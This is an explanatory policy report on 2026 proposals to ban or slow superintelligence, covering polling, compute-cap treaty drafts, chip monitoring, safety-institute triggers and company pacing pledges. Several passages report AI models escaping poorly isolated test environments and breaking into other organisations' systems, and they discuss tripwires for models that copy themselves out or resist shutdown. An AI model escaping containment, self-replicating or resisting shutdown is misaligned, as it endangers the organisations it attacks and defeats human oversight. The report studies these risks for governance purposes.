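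The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the ban more directly. In February 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely US voters agreed with a prohibition in almost the Statement's words, and 9% disagreed. But the ban had the least support of all the principles of this kind in the institute's summary, which drew between 69% and 85% agreement. Some of that support probably reflects a general willingness to agree with reasonable-sounding principles.

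A June 2026 poll from outside the institute found support for a milder policy. Most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) supported measures for deploying AI safely, rather than an outright ban or no regulation. The two results are compatible, since someone who wants proof of safety could choose either a conditional ban or strict safety rules. They suggest that Americans want strong precautions, and that support for a ban depends on the alternatives offered.

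The institute polled adults in only one country, but its head, Anthony Aguirre, said at the launch that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that his organisation had.

### The critics and the organisers' replies

Critics immediately complained that the Statement did not say how a ban would work. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can declare a shared value first and work out plans later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had settled the legal definition of a child. In the debate he called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", arguing that public agreement would give experts a reason to write the law.

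This is a good defence of a petition, but it leaves open whether anyone can write a good law. When pressed, Tegmark described something closer to a licensing system. Companies would have to show a regulator that their products would not cause specified harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and the law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball feared that such a regulator would expand its remit until, for example, unions could block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start by requiring only a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

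Their views on that narrow test were close. Ball had said he would not be very concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law.

Others object that the ban would never end. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* argues that neither condition can be "cleanly met", so opponents could always cite the unmet conditions to keep the prohibition in place. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria. Ball, by contrast, said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He said "until proven safe" bothered him because he could not see how research would continue. Kokotajlo had assumed that the organisers added those words as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

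The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell said in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's reading leaves out the condition of public buy-in, which could stop a company even if it had passed every safety test.

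Judging by the poll, public buy-in may be achievable, at least in the United States. If proof of safety persuaded everyone who wants it, they and the people who already accept development would make up half of adults. Adding the ambiguous group would bring the total to about two-thirds. The scientific condition is more likely to make the ban permanent, because a few respected dissenters might be enough to prevent a consensus.

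Ball also argued that the United States would lose a great deal if it slowed down while other countries did not, and he doubted that governments could agree on a ban. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military power, which countries can win with tools they control. The other, which he called a "suicide race", is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects China to stay out of the second race because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. That is plausible if Chinese leaders share his view that control is impossible for now. If they come to believe that their own engineers have solved the problem, the same desire for power would be a reason to build it.

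US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The Statement's supporters also want those benefits, and think tools short of superintelligence can provide them.

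### What the institute has asked for since

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the ban and both conditions, but places them among more than thirty principles on subjects from child safety to monopolies. Several of these would apply long before anyone came close to superintelligence. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Developers could not design AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control would need an independent review before development began. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

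These additions supply some of the mechanisms that critics found missing, since an official can check for an off-switch or refuse permission for a project. However, the endorsement is looser, and a signature does not show support for each principle. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the declaration.

By September 2026 the institute was asking for immediate national laws. World leaders had just spent several days discussing AI at the UN, where 22 countries declared that it must stay under human control and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In response, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, listed four measures that every country should adopt at once:

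- licences that require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable;
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

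The list includes neither public buy-in nor scientific consensus. A licensing authority would decide whether a system is safe, much as Tegmark had proposed in the debate. A country could adopt all four measures without waiting for a treaty. Market exclusion would put some pressure on developers in countries that refuse to regulate, if those developers want foreign customers. The institute considers the halt to self-improvement the most urgent measure. Four days later, its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit the practice immediately.

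## Draft treaties that limit how much computing power may train an AI

Under three treaty drafts written since 2023, states would limit training compute and track the chips that supply it. The drafts regulate what a developer needs to build superintelligence because no such system exists yet for a government to inspect when enforcing a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. Four researchers at MIRI published it in November 2025, with notes on the reasons for each article.

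### Why drafters regulate chips

A trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy and hide on ordinary disks, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre which program is running inside. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". Chips, however, are physical objects, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

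Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, estimated in a talk on an earlier version that about three factories make all the main processors for the world's AI chips, though he called this speculative (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). Inspectors could plausibly count everything that leaves three factories. Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice because they use so much electricity. One H100 uses about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. However, China is building its own supply chain, and every new supplier gives inspectors more to watch.

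Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. They propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and a developer who tests it afterwards may already have built something dangerous. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver has to brake early because they can't see the edge.

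### The compute cap of 2023

The main provision of Miotti's draft is a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. It applies to armies as well as companies and covers use and even possession. When he published the draft, GPT-4 had been available for eight months. Outsiders estimated that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to switch it off in any country that joined.

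Developers training models with between 10^21 and 10^24 operations could continue if they showed that they followed appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits and forecasts of a model's dangerous abilities. Each government would also have to hold regular drills to show that it could stop a training run at about the moment it crossed the limit, or cut off the public's access to a dangerous model. MIRI's agreement does not require such drills, though they would be useful even to a government that never joined a treaty.

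Miotti drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 2023 proposal for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, in a clause that closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers made almost the same promise about their own arms race and still have their weapons more than fifty years later. Miotti relies on a similar promise to create the inspection agency, so years might pass before anyone checks the cap.

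### From the book's treaty to MIRI's agreement

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, says it was written by people "not well-versed in international law". MIRI's November agreement reuses much of the draft's text, including the training limits, but changes who is in charge and narrows the restrictions on research.

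| | Miotti, 2023 | The book's treaty, 2025 | MIRI's agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 operations | Above 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Supervision begins | Above 10^21 | Above 10^22 | Above 10^22 |
| Existing models above the ban | Nobody may possess or use them | People may run them, with limits on further training | People may run them, with limits on further training |
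| Who decides | Yearly conference of all parties, until they create an agency | Council of 15 countries, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Training runs between the two limits | Developers show that they follow safeguards | Allowed if a new agency raises no objection within 30 days | Inspectors from both countries approve in writing |
| AI research | No restrictions | Restricts all improvements to frontier methods, and all research on alternatives to machine learning | Restricts general-purpose advances and allows specific applications |

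The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on its council, and a conference of all the parties would elect ten more members. The other thirteen members could therefore outvote the United States and China together, and neither country seems likely to accept that for its most valuable technology. The book acknowledges that a strong central agency would require a lot of trust, and suggests a bilateral deal as an alternative. MIRI's later draft takes up that suggestion, which makes the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept but harder for other countries.

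The change in how developers get permission may matter just as much to companies. Under the book's treaty, a project is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can take longer if it gives notice, but governments can appeal against excessive delays. MIRI's agreement sets no deadline, so a Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's project indefinitely. An American inspector could do the same in China, which might discourage both sides from doing so.

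### How the ban becomes a number

Article I of MIRI's agreement forbids parties to develop superintelligence, to try to develop it, or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition identifies the danger more directly than a comparison with human performance does, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets it. The agreement therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained an oversized translation model would be treated as harshly as one that openly aimed to surpass humanity, but inspectors would never have to prove what a developer intended.

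The limits themselves are in Articles II and IV:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and works under supervision.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 operations on post-training, which means further training of a model after its initial training, including any model that predates the agreement.

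The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot take back the published models, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

Suppose a French company wants to train a legal assistant with 5 × 10^22 operations, one four-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Its government reports the plan to the agreement's technical body, along with all the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total operations. The body's staff may examine the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. If both countries' inspectors sign, training can start. The technical body may ask for copies of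 the unfinished model during training, and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits because numbers leave less room for argument over wording. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their example of a limit set below what countries already had is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the major naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. They describe their own numbers as guesses that would need further study.

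The paper describes the ceiling of 10^24 operations as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The ceiling is one-twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4 by most measures, even though it took only about a seventh of the compute. A fixed ceiling therefore allows more capable models as training methods improve.

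### What sixteen chips can do

Governments would also need to limit how much hardware people can run without supervision. Article V sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. That is about as much hardware as a well-funded university laboratory might own, and far more than a household would.

At 16-bit precision, sixteen H100s can perform up to about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. If the chips are busy 40% of the time, they perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 operations.

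Scher and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that the chips run at 50% of capacity and at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast on an H100. The agreement counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer using the faster format would also reach the limits sooner.

| Total operations | Significance | Time at 16-bit, 40% use | Time at 8-bit, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 18 days | 7 days |
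| 10^23 | Ceiling for post-training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | Ceiling for all training | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (estimate) | 100 years | 40 years |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a model without the required approval within weeks, though exceeding the main ceiling would take years. The proposal's justification is that models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless.

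The post-training limit is easier to evade. A small group could download a powerful model, train it further on 16 chips, and pass 10^23 operations in ten weeks to six months. The chips' limited memory would make this difficult with the largest models, but the group would start with abilities that took somebody else far more than 10^24 operations to produce. A lower hardware limit would help, since a limit of eight chips would double every time in the table. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty notes that the book calls a limit half as high clearly safe, and MIRI's researchers say they might have to lower theirs to eight chips.

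Owners of small clusters could also pool their chips. Ten groups with 16 chips each would reach 10^24 operations in about six months if they could train one model efficiently over the internet. The agreement forbids linking chips for this purpose and restricts research into methods that would make such training practical.

### Moving the chips and watching the factories

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster above the limit, register its chips and bring them into declared facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each in one university building would qualify.

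Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, but would be monitored. The university might have to send its servers to a bigger site and use them remotely, as it would rented cloud computing. After that, nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not claim that chips were broken and secretly keep using them.

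The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might first have to build more data-centre space to hold the chips. They suggest an alternative that starts with sites of more than 100,000 chips, which would have ten days to comply. Sites of more than 10,000 chips would follow in the next thirty days. This would make inspectors' work more manageable but give owners of smaller clusters longer to hide them.

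Article VI extends supervision to new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the factory, through testing and assembly, to a declared site. If the technical body could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chip-making machines. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a country that bought the machines and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer. The United States and China could also cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

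Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign as an ordinary party. Scher and colleagues propose copying the way Taiwan's nuclear technology is handled. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States. This precedent helps with the legal problem, but AI chips are harder politically because China would have a veto in the body that supervises Taiwan's most important industry.

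### Who could change the limits

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which can admit others. The council decides by consensus and appoints a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, whose experts maintain the definitions, limits and list of approved training methods. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

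If researchers discovered how to train a dangerous model with only 10^23 operations, the director-general could lower the ceiling the same day. The new ceiling would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A country could therefore restore the old ceiling by withholding its consent if the lower one would hurt its companies. The veto would also prevent either country from raising the limits on its own to help its industry.

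Article XIII allows the technical body to test models trained legally under the agreement, so that the director-general has evidence for deciding when to act. If a model trained with 10^22 operations could do what used to take 10^23, the testers would know that training methods had improved despite the restrictions. They would also look for new ways of using old models, because a better prompting technique can reveal abilities that nobody had noticed. Governments would normally see only a summary of the results, but the director-general could publish details if this might reduce the risk of human extinction.

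Changes to the agreement's purpose or structure count as amendments under Article XIV, and only the Executive Council can adopt them. Other parties may make recommendations, but the council does not have to follow them. All parties attend a review conference every three years, although the paper concedes that AI may change too quickly for that schedule.

### Restricting research

Limits on computing power would not stop AI from improving if researchers kept finding better methods. Article VIII therefore restricts several kinds of research:

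- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or for evading the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Nvidia and its competitors would have to stop improving their AI chips. The draft treaty covers chip efficiency because a secret data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be harder to detect. The technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned outright. Parties could not fund, publish or teach banned research, or allow anyone in their territory to carry it out.

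These restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to defend, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which research is dangerous. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper about machine translation. An official applying Article VIII could easily have approved that research as work on a specific application. To be sure of stopping it, the official would have had to restrict a large amount of ordinary computer science, along with related teaching and publishing.

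In their notes, the authors describe the restrictions as narrow but also write that a ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". It isn't clear that such a ban would be legal in the United States. As a precedent, the authors cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government went to court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this kind of secrecy violates free speech.

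Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think leaving it unrestricted would be worse. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers. A sudden breakthrough could undermine the compute limits with little warning, and a method that needed few chips might escape them altogether. On this view, governments have to restrict the research of some thousands or tens of thousands of specialists to avoid monitoring everyone else's computers.

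That is a convincing argument that limits on compute would not last by themselves, but it doesn't show that a research ban would hold. In his talk, Scher called checking compliance with the ban one of the plan's "weak points", and the proposal acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without anyone noticing. A ban would still slow research considerably, because most researchers want to publish their work and earn a legal salary. The agreement would probably delay superintelligence for longer with the research restrictions than without them, but nobody can say by how much.

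### What people could still do

People could keep using AI that existed when the agreement took effect, such as the versions of ChatGPT available then. These systems could continue to run on monitored chips, and developers could update them within the post-training limit. Researchers could still build systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific purposes. The technical body could authorise training above 10^24 operations for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

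A hospital might therefore get steadily better software for reading scans, while its general-purpose assistant stayed close to its level when the agreement began. The limits could last for decades. The proposal would keep them until there was a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The proposal acknowledges that the world would lose some benefits in the meantime. The United States would also give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information.

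### What the authors concede

The authors acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough about superintelligence to accept their terms. MIRI suggests that the two countries could begin with smaller commitments, and replies that governments often lack the will to adopt a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. That is true of some policies, but it gives a government no reason to expect such a change here.

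They believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but also warn that new capabilities or methods could weaken it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this assessment word for word when the paper appeared under the same title in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026.

MIRI's agreement would leave people free to run existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is no longer a safe basis for leaving today's models unrestricted after the London scientists' warning about cyberattacks in April 2026 and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, although neither proves that these models could help to build superintelligence. The paper says that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people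 run it as well as how they train new ones. The agreement would then need much more intrusive monitoring, and people might lose some of the AI that it was supposed to let them keep.

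## Proposals to build oversight bodies and slowdown tools first

MIRI's agreement would need inspectors, chip registers and a list of approved training methods within months of taking effect, and nobody has built most of this yet. Some scientists and AI company employees think governments should first create the means to oversee or slow AI development, then use them when a stated condition is met, such as a model failing a safety test. A government that doubts superintelligence is close could agree to this, because it would give up very little unless the condition was met.

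Preparing commits governments to something only if they have already agreed what would make them act and who makes the decision. Otherwise, they will have to argue about slowing down again later.

### Emergency plans from Venice

In September 2024, six months after drawing up red lines in Beijing, the IDAIS scientists met in Venice. They wanted states to agree on safety measures regardless of when advanced AI arrives, and their statement proposes three processes for reaching agreement.

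To prepare for emergencies, each state would create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan together. An international body would make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires. A tripwire is an event or test result that triggers a response agreed in advance. For example, if a registered model copied itself out of its test environment, its developer might have to shut it down within hours and alert the authorities in other countries.

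The safety assurance framework deals with models before anything goes wrong, using early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. A developer without approval would have to stop, so this requirement is the closest the Venice plan comes to a way to slow development. After release, automatic checks could shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions its safety case assumed. For example, a customer-service model should stop working if somebody connects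 it to the controls of a power station.

The gap between the early-warning threshold and the red line is the margin for error. A single training run could carry a model across both if the gap is too narrow, but too wide a gap would require developers of fairly ordinary models to write expensive safety cases. The scientists left the size of the gap to be decided later because they thought the field first needed more agreement about the risks.

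They also proposed funds for independent research into AI safety and into ways of checking claims by developers and states. In the text that Noema published after the meeting, the funds would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending, while the archived statement gives only "a significant fraction". The scientists hoped governments, companies and philanthropists would pay, but did not specify how to split the cost among them.

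The Venice signatories wanted states to prepare first and, in the longer term, to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks", a much stronger demand. They gave no date or condition for moving from the first stage to the second.

### A treaty with a trigger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals researchers had published since 2023 and put forward their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Like the drafts by Miotti and MIRI, their treaty sets a compute threshold, but crossing it would not be illegal and would only determine which models the authorities must examine.

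The main decisions would fall to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The treaty would work like this:

1. The institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as methods improve. They may add other measures if compute alone proves a poor guide.
2. Once a developer's model passes the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies test it at intervals during training, with partial or full access to its inner workings.
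3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of human control, some other malfunction, or malicious use.
4. If they find that it does, the states that have joined must make sure that its development pauses.

Accredited private auditors would separately check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Several proposals in the review would let one joint international laboratory train models that no one else may train. Scholefield and colleagues rejected that exemption, so their treaty would not give an approved group a monopoly.

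The paper does not set a number for the threshold. The proposals it reviews start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The exact number matters less here than in a treaty that bans training above the threshold, because a low threshold would mainly create more work for testers.

The wording of the trigger is a bigger problem. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to impose a pause only if the institutes "determine" that it does. Test results for many models could be too inconclusive to support either judgment. The first phrase implies that such a model should be stopped, but the second allows it to continue.

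Test results are likely to be inconclusive because, as the paper explains, small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can think of every dangerous ability to test for. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them still may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician and designing tests to produce it, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help. Such a trial would give a pause a much firmer basis, but it could take longer than the developer needs to finish the model.

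The institutes could put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case that shows the risk is below a set figure. The paper's example is the US nuclear regulator's target for new reactors, a less than one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with much confidence, so the result would depend on how strict the institutes were, as with the Beijing red lines.

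The proposal also leaves open what happens when institutes disagree. An American institute might clear an American model that its Chinese counterpart considers dangerous, and the paper's list of provisions includes no voting rule for that case. China was not on the paper's list of countries that had such institutes, although the paper says the treaty cannot work without China. The paper does not say what a developer would have to show to end a pause.

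### A request for tools and nothing else

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made a single request, that the US government back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They fear that such automation could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

They argued that the world "may need the option to buy time", but they did not request a pause or a slower pace. They named no limit on computing power or capabilities, no deadline, and no event that should make governments use the tools. They did not propose a treaty, say which countries should take part, or ask anything of their own employers. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that it should be possible, which helps explain how senior staff at rival companies could sign the same text.

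Some of them wanted more than the statement requests. In a personal comment published with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. This would remove one cause of delay, since companies know best how their research is organised.

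The signatories did not list the tools either. Some tools from other proposals would help, such as model registers and outside audits. But a limit on training compute would work poorly for automated research, because a company could speed up its work by running thousands of copies of a model it had already trained. Inspectors would need to see how much of the research AI is doing and how much it speeds up the work. A company would probably want to keep both secret.

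According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a related proposal earlier the same month for the US government to help launch a standards body for AI risks. Such a body could define what to measure, but it could not slow anyone down unless governments gave its standards legal force.

### Isolation first, standards later

In the summer of 2026, AI models at several companies got out of poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 13 October, 463 scientists and other experts from 34 countries responded with an open letter making three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quoted in full.

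The first is for organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to contain them much more securely and air-gap them by default. An air-gapped computer has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. To test whether an AI agent can break into a bank, developers can build a copy of a bank's network on isolated machines and let the agent attack that.

The second recommendation is for governments to consult AI and cybersecurity experts and set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models access to the outside world. The third is for developers to report to this body every security incident in which containment fails. The body would keep a record of the incidents and eventually make them public. Otherwise, a company that suffers a breach has good reasons to keep quiet, and its competitors may repeat the mistake.

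This proposal starts with the restriction, which can loosen once the tools exist. That deals with the danger in the meantime, but it is much more expensive than the request in *Pacing the Frontier*. Customers reach most commercial models over the internet, so a developer that air-gapped a model after release would lose nearly all of that model's customers. A bank could still run a model on its own isolated machines to look for weaknesses in its software. Air-gapping is only a default, so some exceptions would be possible. The cost would depend heavily on which models count as cyber-capable, because a model that writes good software is usually also good at finding flaws in it.

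The scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough, CNA reported, a month after leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence.

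LeCun's diagnosis is a weak argument against these recommendations. The scientists themselves accepted that better ordinary security would have prevented some of the breaches. If poor engineering was the cause, containment standards and a public record of failures are sensible remedies, whatever one thinks about extinction. His objection is stronger against citing the incidents as a reason to stop developing AI.

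### The conditions companies attach

Companies could slow down without waiting for governments, and some have said when they would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

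The new condition makes commercial sense, because a company that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the revised policy allows Anthropic to continue. The episode also shows that a trigger is weak if the company that sets it can remove it.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, an article on recursive self-improvement, that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The company said it would spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One blogger found the offer hard to take seriously, writing in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026)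 that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. That is a reasonable suspicion about a leading company's motives, but it does not apply to the governments that would have to impose a pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps:

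- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators station inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
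- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. The other two steps would do the slowing, and both depend on other people. Amodei also wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that he supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China would therefore have to consider slowing down while the United States tried to keep it behind.

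Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. He called independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI pledged to match only Anthropic's first step.

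On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would allow regulators to hold back particular models. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Another would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he left the threshold values to an expert agency.

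Anthropic also took two voluntary steps, which Amodei presented as experiments. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and it might wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later ones more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued.

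Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that no outsider had seen the original schedule. It still accepted that Anthropic had delayed something, because the company had also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. Embedded evaluators might be able to confirm the dates in future, but they could not stop Anthropic from deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Yoshua Bengio had made the general point in April, when he told Fortune (2026) that an agency had to be "really in charge of overseeing these kinds of decisions".

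### Setting the trigger before the danger is visible

A trigger is useful only if it goes off while there is still time to act. The proposals handle this in quite different ways.

| Proposal | What sets off a restriction | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | A model passes an early-warning threshold | National authorities, possibly with independent experts | An approved safety case |
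| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Not stated |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Containment letter | Nothing further: isolation is the default for cyber-capable models | Developers, until an international body sets standards | Safer ways to give models outside access |
| Amodei's waiting period | A large gain in capability | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |

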